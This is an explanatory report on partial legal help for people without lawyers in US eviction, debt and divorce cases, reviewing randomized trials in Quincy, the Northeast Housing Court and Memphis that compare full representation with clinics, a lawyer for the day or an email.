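# Partial legal help for people without lawyers, and what its record predicts for AI legal help

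## What people without lawyers face and what help they can get

In the United States, a person who faces eviction, a lawsuit over an unpaid debt or a divorce usually has no right to a free lawyer. Someone who goes through a court case without a lawyer acting for them is called a self-represented litigant. Some of these people get no help. Others get partial help, meaning any legal help short of full representation, in which a lawyer takes on the whole case and acts for the client until it ends. Partial help can be a leaflet, help with a form, an hour of advice or a lawyer for one morning. Lawyers call it "unbundled" or "limited" assistance.

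There are far fewer free lawyers than people who need one. State courts receive about 20 million civil cases a year, and in an estimated 75 percent of them at least one party has no lawyer, according to Stanford University's *AI tools aim to help tenants in eviction court*. The Legal Services Corporation, the main national funder of civil legal aid, found in *The Justice Gap Report* (2022) that low-income Americans got no legal help, or not enough, for 92 percent of their civil legal problems. The offices it funds closed just over 771,000 cases in 2025, according to its *New LSC report shows rise in cases involving domestic violence*. Even if all of those had been state court cases, they would equal only about one in twenty of the cases in which someone lacks a lawyer.

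Legal aid offices already ration their help by giving most clients only partial help. Legal Aid of Nebraska's *2025 Impact Report* counts 12,878 closed cases, of which 9,823 involved advice or brief assistance and 3,055 involved extended representation. A right to counsel, a law that entitles some litigants to a free lawyer, reduces the shortage but doesn't end it. Twenty-six states, cities and counties have passed such laws for tenants facing eviction, according to *Right to Counsel*, a 2026 guide for advocates by Pollock, who coordinates the national campaign for these laws. In New York City, which has such a law, the share of tenants with a lawyer under the programme fell from 71 percent in fiscal year 2021 to 42 percent in fiscal year 2024, according to the City Comptroller's *Evictions Up, Representation Down*.

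Most people could realistically get only partial help, so the question is which kinds change what happens in court. The same question now applies to AI, since a chatbot that explains a summons or drafts a court form is also a form of partial help.

### An eviction, a debt suit and a divorce

Stanford Law School's Rhode Center estimates that landlords in the United States file more than 3.5 million eviction cases a year. The filing rate varies widely from place to place. According to the Eviction Lab, a research group that tracks filings, landlords in Atlanta filed one case for every four renters in 2025, while the filing rate in New York City was 5 percent.

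An eviction usually starts with a written notice from the landlord, for instance to pay the overdue rent or leave. If the tenant does neither, the landlord sues, and the tenant receives a summons and a complaint that sets out the landlord's case. In California, as in many other states, the tenant must then file a written response, called an answer, to contest the lawsuit. California recently extended its long-standing deadline for this from five days to ten, according to a brief on the state's evictions by Nelson and Dueñas, who work for two California tenant organisations.

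If the tenant doesn't file an answer in time, the landlord can ask for a default judgment, a judgment for the party who sued, given because the defendant did not answer or appear. According to *Eviction*, a self-help guide from Disability Rights California, the sheriff posts a notice to vacate seven to nine days later and returns in another five to seven days to lock the tenant out. Among the California cases with usable records, Nelson and Dueñas found that more than 46 percent ended in default, and that in 96 percent of those defaults the tenant had never filed an answer. The records are incomplete for several of the largest counties, so the statewide share of defaults could be somewhat different.

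Some of these tenants had a possible defense. *Justice for All*, from Stanford Law School, describes a Los Angeles man who stopped paying rent and moved out after his ceiling collapsed, then missed the deadline in the small print of the court papers. Most tenants treat such papers as if the outcome were already decided, according to *The Tenant Power Toolkit in 2023*, the annual review of an online tool for California tenants. Only about half of New York City tenants facing eviction come to court, City Limits reported, using figures from the city's Independent Budget Office, and that share has stayed near 50 percent since the right to counsel began there in 2017.

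A tenant who does come to court may settle before speaking to a judge. Many courts first send tenants without lawyers to talk to the landlord's lawyer in the hallway, where, Pollock writes, they often come under pressure to accept the landlord's terms. Even for a tenant who is going to move, those terms can determine how long the tenant has to leave, whether the landlord also gets a judgment for the rent, and whether an eviction stays on the tenant's record. Greiner, Jiménez and Lupica, in *Engaging Financially Distressed Consumers* (2015), retell the story of a tenant who had taken advice from a legal aid lawyer, read self-help material, and brought photographs of the defects in her apartment. In the hallway she showed none of the photographs and raised none of her defences. She explained, "It didn't come up." She had the information she needed but no way to use it under pressure, a problem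 that more information alone may not solve.

A debt case against a consumer follows much the same course as a case against a tenant. A bank, or a company that has bought the overdue account, files the suit and has a summons delivered. Sometimes the summons goes to the wrong address, or the person paid to deliver it does not do so properly. More often, according to Greiner and colleagues, the consumer gets the papers and does nothing. They suspect that shame, guilt and anxiety are much of the reason. Yet the consumer may have a good defence, because the debt may be too old to sue on, the amount may be wrong, or the company may be unable to prove that it owns the account.

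Stanford Law School notes that several places report default rates of 90 to 95 percent in debt cases, compared with 20 to 40 percent in evictions. After a default judgment, the creditor can take part of the consumer's wages or seize assets, and the judgment can hurt the person's chances of getting credit, housing or work for decades. Default also removes the only party with a reason to check the creditor's paperwork. The Stanford researchers found that requests for default judgment quite often fell short of the legal requirements, and checking the documents took them more than 30 minutes per case.

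In an uncontested divorce, where the spouses agree or the other spouse does not object, the person without a lawyer has to start the case and keep it moving. Details vary by state, but typically one spouse fills in a petition, pays a filing fee or asks the court to waive it, has the papers delivered to the other spouse, and files proof of delivery. After a waiting period, the court needs more papers, such as signed statements from the spouses and a draft of the final order. A judge then signs the order or holds a short hearing. The clerk may reject a form at almost any of these steps because a signature or an attachment is missing. Clerks often cannot fully explain how to fix the problem, because the law bars them from giving legal advice. A Los Angeles clerk told Stanford's researchers that this rule kept her from helping people she saw struggling with forms.

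Someone who gives up on getting a divorce stays married rather than losing by default. Giving up also leaves little trace. Greiner and Pattanayak (2012), in *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance*, make this point about bankruptcy and asylum, where the individual must also start the case. Court files there contain only people who persisted through the paperwork, so researchers who study the files miss everyone who stopped earlier.

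### Who has a lawyer

The other side in these cases nearly always has a lawyer. The Rhode Center describes the typical eviction or debt suit as one between an institution with a lawyer and an individual without one. *Eviction representation statistics for landlords and tenants absent special intervention* (2023), compiled by Pollock's campaign, the National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel (NCCRC), reports that on average 4 percent of tenants and 83 percent of landlords have lawyers in eviction cases. The tenant figures range from 0 percent in Maricopa County, Arizona, to 20 percent in Maine. The statistics come from local reports that differ in age and method, and they include little data from rural areas, where fewer landlords may use lawyers.

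| Place | Tenants with a lawyer | Landlords with a lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| Average of local reports, no special programme | 4% | 83% |
| San Mateo County | 4% | 93% |
| Los Angeles County, 2023 | 14% | 92% |
| San Francisco, with a right to counsel | 45% | 96% |

The two Bay Area rows come from *Evictions in the Nine-County Bay Area* (2025), a study by the region's housing finance authority (BAHFA). The study also found default rates of 30 to 50 percent in nearly every county.

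*A Blueprint for Expanding Access to Justice* (Engstrom, Hagan and colleagues, 2025) draws on records of about 150,000 filings and more than 100 interviews with court users in Los Angeles County, which has the largest trial court in the country. Landlords filed some 47,000 eviction cases there in 2023. More than half of the tenants filed no answer, and 32 percent of the cases ended in default judgment. Landlords presumably dropped or settled many of the other unanswered cases once the tenant had paid or moved. Nearly 92 percent of landlords had lawyers, compared with about 14 percent of tenants. Between 2019 and 2023, tenants answered less often and the gap in representation widened, according to LawNext's *Stanford and L.A. Superior Court Unveil Blueprint for Court Modernization* (2025). California has since extended the five-day deadline that applied to these cases, which may have raised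 the answer rate.

### From a text reminder to a full lawyer

The kinds of help differ in how much they leave the litigant to do. In rough order of intensity:

- A notice or reminder tells the litigant that a deadline or hearing is coming. The Los Angeles court is testing a plainer eviction notice with text messages.
- A leaflet or self-help guide explains the law and the procedure, and the reader does the rest. Greiner and colleagues designed theirs with cartoons of the courtroom and sticky notes for the calendar.
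- A guided form is a computer program that asks questions and fills in the court document from the replies. One free California tool also picks out possible defences and can sometimes file the answer electronically, as the radio station KCRW explained to its listeners.
- Advice by phone puts the litigant in touch with a lawyer or paralegal who hears the facts and suggests what to do.
- A clinic or workshop does this in person, often with someone to look over the forms. (A law school "clinic" can also mean students who take on whole cases, which is full representation.)
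- A non-lawyer helper in court, often called a navigator, goes with the litigant, explains what is happening and helps with papers, but generally may not argue the case.
- A lawyer for the day waits at the courthouse and acts for the litigant on the day of a hearing, for instance in the hallway negotiation, and no further.
- Full representation covers everything from the answer to the end of the case.

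In practice, these kinds of help are combined. Greiner and colleagues wrote in 2015 that the main form of help for people on low and moderate incomes was self-help material plus a little guidance from a professional.

More intensive help sometimes comes too late. A lawyer for the day meets only the tenants who come to court, so they can do little for the Los Angeles tenants who never filed an answer. A text message could reach those tenants in time, but it would not give them someone to negotiate for them.

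### How researchers measure the difference

Anyone deciding how to spend a legal aid budget needs to know whether partial help is better than no help, and how far it falls short of full representation by a lawyer. Researchers need a different comparison to answer each question, as an invented example shows.

Suppose 200 tenants ask a legal aid office for a lawyer, and the office has room for 100. It draws lots and offers a lawyer to the 100 winners. The other 100 get a leaflet and form the control group, the people in a study who do not get the help being tested. When the cases end, 50 of the winners still have their homes, compared with 36 of the control group. The difference of 14 percentage points is the effect of the offer, which statisticians call the intention-to-treat effect. Because the lottery alone decided who was in each group, only the offer or chance can explain the difference.

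Some people will not take up an offer. Suppose 80 of 100 winners got a lawyer, while 10 of 100 people in the control group found one elsewhere. The offer then got lawyers for 70 more tenants per 100. If it made no difference to anyone else, those 70 account for all 14 extra homes saved, an effect of 20 percentage points (14 divided by 70). This estimated effect on people who used the help because they got the offer is called the effect of use.

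Both numbers are useful. Greiner and Pattanayak defend measuring the effect of the offer because an office controls only whom it offers help. They compare the office to a football coach choosing between passing and running, who should count the yards gained per pass he calls, including passes that nobody catches. If only 3 percent of the people offered help got a lawyer, excellent results for those few would not make the programme a success.

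The question a study answers depends on what its control group gets. Here, everyone who wasn't offered a lawyer got a leaflet, so the 14-point difference shows how much better the offer of a lawyer did than a leaflet. It doesn't show whether the leaflet helped, which would require a third group that got neither. If both groups had kept 36 homes, the leaflet and the lawyer might have helped equally, or neither might have helped.

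A law sometimes creates a comparison without random assignment, which is called a natural experiment. Suppose a city gives tenants a right to counsel in its northern districts but not in the south. The share who keep their homes rises from 36 to 47 percent in the north and from 36 to 39 percent in the south. A researcher would credit the law with 8 percentage points, the north's 11-point rise minus the south's 3-point rise. This estimate assumes that the north would otherwise have changed as the south did. If rents had soared in only one half of the city, the estimate would be wrong.

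People most often make a third comparison, between the win rates of everyone who had a lawyer and everyone who did not. Among all 200 tenants in the lottery, 54 of the 90 who had a lawyer might have kept their homes, or 60 percent, compared with 32 of the 110 who did not, or 29 percent. That gap is 31 points, although using a lawyer added only 20 points. The gap comes out too large if most of the 20 tenants who never called back lost and most of the 10 who found a lawyer elsewhere won.

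The distortion can be worse when lawyers choose the cases. Pollock acknowledges that legal aid lawyers traditionally put the most effort into the cases they think strongest. Greiner and Pattanayak cite a volunteer-lawyer project at the US Board of Immigration Appeals. The board credited the lawyers with better outcomes, although the project had picked the most meritorious cases for them. Legal Aid of Nebraska advertises a success rate of 91 percent, but nobody can tell how much of it is due to the lawyers without knowing how many of those clients would have won anyway. Adjusting for what is in the court file helps only a little, since files seldom record how persistent or articulate a person is. The bias can also make lawyers look less effective than they are. About half of the studies of juvenile courts link having a lawyer with harsher outcomes, probably because judges appoint lawyers for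 the children they already expect to lock up.

Randomly assigning offers of help removes these distortions, but only among people who asked for help. In a 2006 comparison of unemployment benefit appeals in Boston, win rates differed by 19 to 24 percentage points between claimants with and without representation. When Greiner and Pattanayak randomized offers of help from Harvard law students in the same kind of appeal, they detected no difference in win rates. The results may differ partly because the 2006 figures covered only claimants who attended their hearings.

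## Eviction trials comparing a full lawyer with limited help

Greiner and Pattanayak also worked with the statistician Jonathan Hennessy to compare the offer of full representation with some form of limited help in two Massachusetts eviction courts. The results in the two courts were very different.

The trials grew out of a campaign for a right to counsel. A Boston Bar Association task force wanted to identify the eviction cases in which only full representation would work. After consulting experienced housing judges and lawyers, it settled on three kinds: cases where the tenant had a disability connected with the landlord's reason for the eviction, cases where the landlord accused the tenant of a related crime, and cases where the tenant would suffer a substantial injustice without a lawyer. The third category was the loosest and depended on factors such as the tenant's vulnerability, possible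 defences and ability to afford to stay. Three charitable foundations paid for pilot projects, which began taking clients in two courts in spring 2009. The researchers worked without pay on condition that they could publish whatever they found.

Eviction cases in Massachusetts move quickly. Once the landlord sues, the clerk sets the trial for the first available date at least ten days later. A tenant can get an automatic two-week postponement by promptly filing discovery requests, which are formal demands for documents and information from the landlord. A landlord who wins a judgment for possession must usually wait another ten days for a writ of execution, the order that allows a constable to remove the tenant. Landlords and tenants negotiate with these dates in mind, so a correctly completed form has some value by itself.

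### Quincy District Court

Greater Boston Legal Services, the legal aid office in the Quincy trial, wrote to tenants soon after their landlords sued them. Its lawyers put a case forward for the trial only if they thought full representation would turn a likely loss into a good result. *How Effective Are Limited Legal Assistance Programs?* (Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy, 2012) calls this a "can we help here" screen. The lawyers also ran a clinic of two to three hours, where they explained the eviction process and helped tenants fill in their answer and discovery forms. Nearly all the tenants in the trial got this help, whether or not they were also offered a lawyer.

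The researchers randomly chose 76 of the 129 tenants and offered them full representation. Of these tenants, 93 percent accepted, while only 4 percent of the 53 tenants in the control group found a full lawyer elsewhere.

Of the tenants offered a full lawyer, 66 percent kept their homes, compared with 38 percent of the control group, so the offer raised the share by 28 percentage points. The offer also raised the share of tenants who had a full lawyer by 89 points, which implies that having one raised the chance of keeping the home by about 31 points.

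In *Randomized Evaluation in Access To Justice*, a set of slides on both trials, Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy (2013) estimated that the offer of a full lawyer let between 17 and 39 more tenants in every 100 keep their homes. That range comes from a statistical model, and a simpler calculation from the raw shares gives a wider one, roughly 11 to 45. A trial of 129 tenants is too small to show whether the gain was moderate or very large, but chance alone is a poor explanation for it.

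Landlords won a judgment for possession against 18 percent of the tenants with the offer and 77 percent of the control group. They obtained a writ of execution against 12 percent and 60 percent, respectively. Since 34 percent of the tenants with the offer lost their homes but only 18 percent had a judgment against them, at least 16 percent must have moved out without one. Avoiding a judgment matters to a tenant who has to show a rental history to the next landlord. In the control group, at least 15 percent kept their homes even though the landlord had a judgment.

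The researchers added up what each side ended up owing the other and compared it with the landlord's claim plus the rent that fell due during the case. They expressed the result in months of rent. On average, the tenants with the offer came out 9.4 months ahead of the landlord's claim, and the control group 1.9 months ahead. The true difference between the groups could be anywhere from under one month to 13 months, because results in the group with the offer varied so much that a few very large ones must have pulled up its average. The researchers thought that, if anything, their measure understated the tenants' gains, but it assumes that everybody paid what the court ordered or the parties agreed.

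In Quincy, judges had to deal with a case less often when the tenant was offered a full lawyer, 1.4 times on average compared with 2.0. They also seem to have made fewer contested rulings, although that difference could be chance. The cases did last longer, 104 days on average compared with 69. These results are relevant because judges sometimes worry that more lawyers will mean more work for the court.

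These results apply to tenants whom experienced lawyers chose because the lawyers expected to make a difference in their cases. The researchers did not randomize the cases the lawyers screened out, so the trial cannot show whether the lawyers would have done just as well with those.

### The Housing Court

The other trial took place mostly in the Northeast Housing Court, a specialist housing court that sits in Lawrence and Lynn. The legal aid office there, Neighborhood Legal Services, waited for tenants to call. Tenants had to come to the office to enter the trial. They either met a lawyer or, if the landlord had already sued, attended a clinic of 60 to 90 minutes that helped them with the answer and discovery forms. The lawyers did little to screen the cases and did not strictly apply the bar association's three categories. More than half of the 184 tenants came in after receiving the landlord's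 notice but before any lawsuit.

The researchers randomly offered full representation to 85 of these tenants. They referred the other 99 to a lawyer for the day, who could help if the case came to court. That lawyer usually spent 10 to 25 minutes in the hallway learning the facts, then represented the tenant in negotiations with the landlord and in a mediation session of 20 to 30 minutes. The lawyer did not write motions (requests for the judge to decide something) or speak for these tenants in front of the judge.

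Again, most people wanted a full lawyer and few could find one without the offer. About 82 percent of the tenants who got the offer had full representation, compared with 7 or 8 percent of the others. Fewer tenants used the lawyer for the day than the researchers had expected. Only about 57 percent of the control tenants whose cases reached court did so, although staff had told them about the service and the desk was near the courtroom doors. The rest may not have understood that they could use it, or may have had no energy to seek help again after applying for a full lawyer and being turned down.

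Tenants with the offer received an average of 12.4 hours of a lawyer's time, compared with 1.7 hours for the control group. The control group's figure is probably too high, because it assumes that a lawyer for the day spent two hours on a case every time it was called.

The two groups got almost the same results. At the end of the dispute, 33 percent of the tenants with the offer and 34 percent of the control group still had their homes. Among tenants who first called after their landlords had sued, 26 percent of the offer group kept their homes, compared with 34 percent of the control group. Measured against the landlord's claim, the offer group came out ahead by 1.8 months of rent and the control group by 1.6 months.

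Greiner and colleagues had expected full lawyers to do clearly better than limited help. They had also hoped that the lawyers would settle disputes before landlords sued. Among tenants who sought help before being sued, half of those offered a full lawyer ended up in court, compared with 60 percent of those not offered one. With only about 100 people in this group, that gap could easily be chance.

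The trial could have missed a sizable effect on whether tenants kept their homes. The researchers' estimates run from 7 percentage points worse with the offer to 9 points better. These figures also come from a model that adjusts for the tenants' backgrounds, and they look narrow for 184 people. Calculated from the raw shares, the range is about 15 points worse to 13 points better. For the trial to have the usual four-in-five chance of detecting an effect, the true effect would have had to be around 20 points. The trial would have had only about an even chance of detecting a 14-point effect, the size of the one in the invented lottery.

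The financial result is similarly uncertain, as the offer could have left tenants up to 1.7 months of rent better off than the referral or 1.1 months worse off. The offer may also have given tenants more time to move. Those who had to leave got an average of 113 days with the offer and 82 without it. But this comparison includes only 57 tenants, and the gain was mostly among those who would have had a long time to leave anyway.

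The researchers weren't much troubled that the effect might be modest. They argue that legal aid offices turn away so many people that an expensive service should have to show large gains over a cheap one. The arithmetic partly supports this argument. If the offer saved 9 more homes for every 100 tenants and took 10.7 extra hours per tenant, each additional home would take about 119 hours of lawyers' time. In those hours, the office could have referred roughly 70 more tenants to the lawyer for the day. Whether that would be a better use of the time depends on what the lawyer for the day achieves compared with the clinic alone, which the trial didn't measure.

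### Why the two trials disagree

The table below puts the two trials side by side, using figures from Greiner and colleagues and the Housing Court article.

| | Quincy: offer of a full lawyer | Quincy: no offer | Housing Court: offer of a full lawyer | Housing Court: referral to lawyer for the day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenants who kept the home | 66% | 38% | 33% | 34% |
| Months of rent gained | 9.4 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
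| Cases with a demand for a jury | 81% | 74% | 18% | 9% |
| Tenant's motions before judgment, per case | 1.4 | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Average length of case in days | 104 | 69 | 92 | 71 |

Three of the four groups had similar results on the outcomes that matter most to tenants. The exception was the Quincy group offered a full lawyer, which did better. An explanation therefore has to cover both why the two Housing Court groups didn't differ from each other and why they fared about as badly as the Quincy tenants who had only the clinic.

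Neighborhood Legal Services attributed the difference to case selection. Without a screen like the one in Quincy, it argued, many of its clients had cases that no lawyer could have saved. This would explain both results, because weak cases lose with or without a lawyer. Greiner and colleagues disagreed. If even some of the Housing Court cases had been winnable with a full lawyer, they wrote, the offer group should have done at least a little better, but the two groups' results were nearly identical. The trial is too small to support that argument, however. If a third of the Housing Court cases were like those in Quincy and gained 28 points from the offer, while the rest gained nothing, the overall effect would be about 9 points, which is at the edge of the researchers' own range and well inside the wider one. Selection therefore remains a good candidate explanation.

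The way tenants came into the study may also have affected the result. Neighborhood Legal Services helped people who had found its number, called and then come to a meeting. Such people may be better organised than most, and so need a lawyer less. This can't be the whole explanation, because well-organised tenants with limited help should have done better in the Housing Court than the Quincy control group did, and they didn't. Their cases must also have been weaker, or the court harder on tenants, for the explanation to hold.

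The researchers were more interested in how the lawyers worked. The Quincy lawyers were combative, filing nearly eight times as many motions before judgment as the Housing Court lawyers, and their clients were more than four times as likely to have demanded a jury. Jury trials are hard to schedule, and a landlord who isn't receiving rent loses money with every delay, so these steps give the landlord a reason to offer better terms. The Housing Court lawyers told the researchers that they studied the law and facts, had homes inspected and negotiated with the other side. They rarely filed motions or pressed for a jury. Their clients and the tenants helped by lawyers for the day filed almost the same number of motions, even though the lawyers for the day were not free to file them.

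A jury demand can't have been enough by itself, because 74 percent of the Quincy control group also demanded one and most of them lost their homes. Greiner and colleagues suggest that the threat of a jury trial works only when it comes from a lawyer who could try the case. They also cite two randomized trials of lawyers for children in juvenile court, by Stapleton and Teitelbaum (1972). In one court, the offer of a lawyer cut the share of children whom judges found delinquent from 56 to 40 percent. In the other, where proceedings were informal and the judge discouraged lawyers from insisting on their clients' rights, the offer had no discernible effect.

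That comparison is suggestive, but a lawyer's style is hard to treat as a separate cause. A lawyer with a weak case has few motions worth filing, so the quiet approach in the Housing Court may have resulted from weak cases. It may also have been a sensible response to the court, where one judge heard almost all the cases and a lawyer who would soon appear before him again had reason not to fill his calendar with motions. The full lawyers were also only two people, each working half time on the project, so the style may have been particular to them.

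The judges are a less promising explanation, since the researchers reported that judges in both courts pushed the parties hard to settle. In Quincy, though, tenants and landlords who came to court went straight to the hallway to negotiate, and mediation was rare. In the Housing Court, the parties almost always met with a housing specialist before their case reached the judge. Housing specialists were court employees who did much more than ordinary mediators. They investigated the facts, proposed terms and told the parties how the judge would probably rule. Parties settled so often that only 7 of the 137 cases that went to court had a hearing with evidence.

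A specialist like that might leave little for a lawyer to do. The specialists may have protected tenants who came without lawyers, so that a full lawyer had nothing to add, or they may have steered everyone towards the same mediocre settlement, which lawyers couldn't change. The low share of tenants who kept their homes points towards the second explanation, but only if the cases in the two courts were equally strong. The trial can't show what would have happened without the specialists, because both groups in the Housing Court met them.

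The most encouraging possible explanation is that the limited help in the Housing Court was good enough to match a full lawyer. Greiner and colleagues say that on this reading the office had got the level of help about right. They could not fully accept it, because both groups did so much worse than the Quincy tenants with full lawyers. Also, more than a third of the control tenants in court apparently had neither a full lawyer nor the lawyer for the day. If the lawyer for the day was what made the control group do as well as the offer group, these tenants should have lowered the control group's average. Either they did not need that help, or lawyers of either kind made little difference beyond the clinic in that court and with those cases. Neighborhood Legal Services believed that tenants who used its services did better than those who didn't. The researchers did not check, because the tenants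 who came back for more help may simply have been more determined.

Landlords were also less likely to have lawyers in the Housing Court cases (around 60 percent) than in the Quincy ones (about 90 percent), which should have helped unrepresented tenants in the Housing Court. But more of the tenants there needed interpreters, and fewer lived in public housing or had a federal rent voucher. A voucher gives a tenant extra legal protection, but it also makes going to trial more frightening, since a tenant who loses can lose the voucher too.

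The offer brought tenants in the Housing Court much more of a lawyer's time, so identical service does not explain the lack of a difference there. Demanding a jury was not enough to win in Quincy. But each court had its own combination of case selection, lawyering style, judges, housing specialists and quality of limited help. The researchers randomized tenants within a court and could not randomize the courts, the legal aid offices or the lawyers' methods. They prefer the style explanation but label that preference speculation. J-PAL's *Legal Representation and Housing Court Cases in the United States*, a summary from a research centre for randomized trials, also concludes that the researchers could not separate the amount of legal help from its style. Doing so would take a trial in a single court that assigned tenants at random to lawyers working in different ways, or that included both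 cases the lawyers would accept and cases they would turn away.

The Boston Bar Association's task force drew a much firmer conclusion. It correctly said that the Housing Court trial had compared different levels of legal representation, and it argued that this explained the lack of a difference between the groups. It then noted that a third of the tenants in both groups had kept their homes, well above the state average, and took this as confirmation that representation mattered in the Housing Court as well as in Quincy. The trials were designed to replace weak comparisons like this one. These tenants had gone to an office to seek help, and most had filed an answer, so they would probably have done better than average even without a lawyer. The Quincy result is good evidence for giving full lawyers to tenants chosen as they were there, but the Housing Court result doesn't support extending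 that policy to the tenants in that trial.

### What the trials leave open about limited help

Neither trial had a group that got no help, though accounts of the Quincy trial often obscure this. The task force describes the control group as tenants who lacked representation, and J-PAL writes that they were offered neither full nor limited services. Nearly all of them had in fact spent two or three hours at a clinic and left with completed forms. The 28-point gap in Quincy measures what a full lawyer added to that help. The near-zero gap in the Housing Court measures what a full lawyer added compared with a clinic and a referral to the lawyer for the day. Neither number measures the effect of the limited help itself. In a trial in Memphis, the control group got almost no help. A study in California compared tenants with and without help on forms, but it did not assign them at random.

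The forms seem to have had some effect. In the Housing Court, tenants filed an answer in over 80 percent of the cases that went to court, whereas in Los Angeles more than half filed nothing. Only one of the 137 cases ended in a judgment because the tenant never appeared. Some of that must be due to the kind of people who come to a legal aid office. But a cluster of control cases in the Housing Court also ended exactly 24 days after the landlord sued, which is stronger evidence. That is the ten-day minimum before trial plus the two-week postponement for filing discovery, with a settlement on the trial date. Greiner and colleagues treated the cluster as a problem for their statistics, but it also shows that the clinic's forms had their intended legal effect. Those tenants got two more weeks to stay in their homes and prepare. The trial cannot show whether they also got better terms.

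The legal aid lawyers in Quincy occasionally helped control-group tenants with a written motion, but did not argue it in court or negotiate with the landlord. This is called ghostwriting because the tenant files the document as their own. In one case, a ghostwritten motion led the court to dismiss the landlord's case, though no lawyer argued for the tenant in court.

The lawyer still had to notice that this tenant had grounds for a motion, choose the right one and write it. A general leaflet or a blank form leaves all of that to the tenant. Because the tenant was in the control group, the dismissal counted towards that group's results and slightly reduced the measured advantage of a full lawyer.

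## Trials comparing a lawyer with almost no help

Nearly all the tenants in the two Massachusetts trials went to a clinic, so those trials could not show how much a lawyer helps compared with almost no help. A larger trial in Memphis, Tennessee, came much closer, because the tenants who lost the lottery got only an email. The economists Caspi and Rafkin ran the trial with The Works, a local housing nonprofit, and describe it in *Legal Assistance for Evictions* (2024). The study was still a working paper in May 2026, when they discussed it in *How Lawyers and Rental Assistance Impact Eviction Cases* (2026), an episode of Proof Over Precedent, a podcast that Greiner hosts.

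### The Memphis lottery

Memphis is a hard place for tenants to fight eviction. In the surrounding county, 91 percent of landlords and 5 percent of tenants have lawyers. Under Tennessee law, any amount of unpaid rent can lead to eviction, and tenants can't cite a landlord's failure to make repairs in their defense unless they gave notice of the problem before withholding rent.

From early 2022 to November 2023, The Works mailed postcards to every address with an eviction filing, emailed people who had previously asked for help with rent, and took applications through a short online form. To enter the lottery, a tenant needed an open eviction case and a hearing date that left a lawyer time to act. Unlike the office in Quincy, The Works did not choose cases by whether it thought a lawyer could win them. The average applicant reported an income of about $1,370 a month, rent of about $970 and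 nearly $3,000 in arrears.

Sixteen lawyers took the cases. Two were on the staff of The Works and regularly defended evictions. The other 14 practised in fields such as estates and personal injury and had only brief training. They received a flat fee that rose from $250 to $325 a case, according to the programme's own report, which Pollock's campaign has put online. Clients got full representation, including negotiation, motions and a trial if necessary. The Works told the lawyers to begin by asking for a continuance (a postponement of the hearing).

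The email to the control group explained that a landlord could not remove them until ten days after a judgment. It also told them how to look up a court date and listed places to ask for rent money, shelter and legal aid. No group went without the email, so the trial can't show whether the email helped.

Caspi and Rafkin report that the trial offered a lawyer to 307 tenants and had 833 controls. Their tables suggest that 307 is the number who ended up with a lawyer, because about 35 percent of the 1,140 tenants, or roughly 400, won the first lottery. This doesn't affect the results, since the researchers compared the winners of that lottery with everyone else.

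Winning the lottery raised a tenant's chance of having one of the programme's lawyers by 61 percentage points. Within 180 days of the filing, landlords had won an eviction judgment against 61 percent of the control group. The offer of a lawyer cut that share by about 14 points. Having a lawyer cut it by 22.5 points, with the true figure probably between 13 and 32. Having a lawyer also reduced what the average tenant owed under a judgment by about $1,200, from $2,311, and raised the share of cases that the landlord dropped or settled by 17 points, from 32 percent.

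The staff lawyers' clients avoided judgments somewhat more often than the other lawyers' clients, but the difference could be due to chance. So the result doesn't seem to have depended on two unusually good specialists, as it might have in Massachusetts, where only a few lawyers handled the cases.

### When the rent money ran out

During the first part of the trial, the county was still running a $100 million pandemic programme that paid tenants' overdue rent. A payment usually covered the arrears and at least a month of future rent, and it averaged about $4,000 among tenants in the trial. The lawyers could speed up a tenant's application and then offer the landlord faster payment in exchange for dropping the case. A postponement gave the money time to arrive. If the landlord refused, the tenant could sometimes get the payment directly.

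The rent programme closed to new applicants at the end of August 2022 and made its last payments that December. The lottery continued for another eleven months, so Caspi and Rafkin could estimate the effect of having a lawyer with and without the rent payments.

| Within 180 days of filing | Effect of a lawyer with rent money (March–December 2022) | Effect of a lawyer without it (January–November 2023) |
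|---|---|---|
| Eviction judgment | −37 points, from 57% | −8 points, from 67% |
| Case dropped or settled | +26 points, from 35% | +9 points, from 27% |
| Order for the sheriff to remove the tenant | −37 points, from 37% | −1 point, from 40% |
| Average owed under a judgment | −$1,795, from $2,110 | −$639, from $2,625 |
| Postponement | +33 points, from 50% | +38 points, from 46% |

In the right-hand column, only the effect on postponements is clearly different from zero. The lawyers kept asking for more time after the money ended, and they still slowed cases down. Even in 2023, judgments within 30 days fell by 19 points. Most of that gain had disappeared by 180 days, presumably because the tenant still owed the rent when the postponed hearing was held.

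With only 466 tenants in the second period, the 8-point estimate is consistent with anything from a 21-point fall in judgments to a 6-point rise, so lawyers without rent money may still prevent some judgments. The change of about 29 points between the two periods is hard to put down to chance. The researchers had also registered this comparison ten days before the payments stopped, although by then the trial was nine months old and some court results were in.

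It is harder to tell whether the rent money caused the change, since Caspi and Rafkin did not randomize it and other things may have changed at about the same time. They first matched their tenants to the rent programme's payment records and found that, while the money lasted, the offer of a lawyer raised the share of tenants who got a payment by 24 percentage points. So the lawyers were bringing in money that their clients would otherwise have missed.

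They next estimated how much of the lawyers' effect went through those payments. The offer cut judgments by 21 points among tenants who applied while payments were available, and by 4 points among those who applied afterwards. The 21-point effect shrank to 14 points when the researchers controlled for whether a tenant had received a payment, and to 9 with a finer adjustment for when the money arrived. By this estimate, the payments account for between 41 and 72 percent of the gap between the two periods. In the 2026 interview, Rafkin put the share at about half.

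This method, called mediation analysis, relies on the strong assumption that tenants who got payments did not differ in unmeasured ways from those who didn't. There is reason to doubt this. Rafkin told Greiner that in his other research, tenants on good terms with their landlords were more likely to complete the rent application, because it needed the landlord's paperwork. A cooperative landlord might also have been more willing to drop the case without payment, and the method would then overstate the effect of the money.

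To get round the problem, Caspi and Rafkin used the rent programme's backlog. How easily a tenant could get a payment depended partly on how busy the programme was in the week they applied, which has little to do with the landlord's temper. The resulting estimates are in the same direction but imprecise. They also found that lawyers did most to prevent judgments among the groups of tenants for whom they did most to secure payments.

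They also looked for other explanations. The mix of applicants changed a little in 2023, but adjusting for this slightly widened the gap. Eviction filings in the county did not jump, and staff lawyers handled at least as large a share of the cases as before. It is harder to explain why the lawyers' effect was largest in the last months before the payments ended, when the chance of getting a payment had been falling since September 2022. Perhaps lawyers helped most when payments were hardest to get.

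On balance, rent money is the best explanation for much of the decline, though the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that lawyers reduced judgments over the whole trial. The paper discloses that Rafkin's partner directed The Works' rent assistance for part of the trial. This is unlikely to have affected the main outcomes, which came from public court records.

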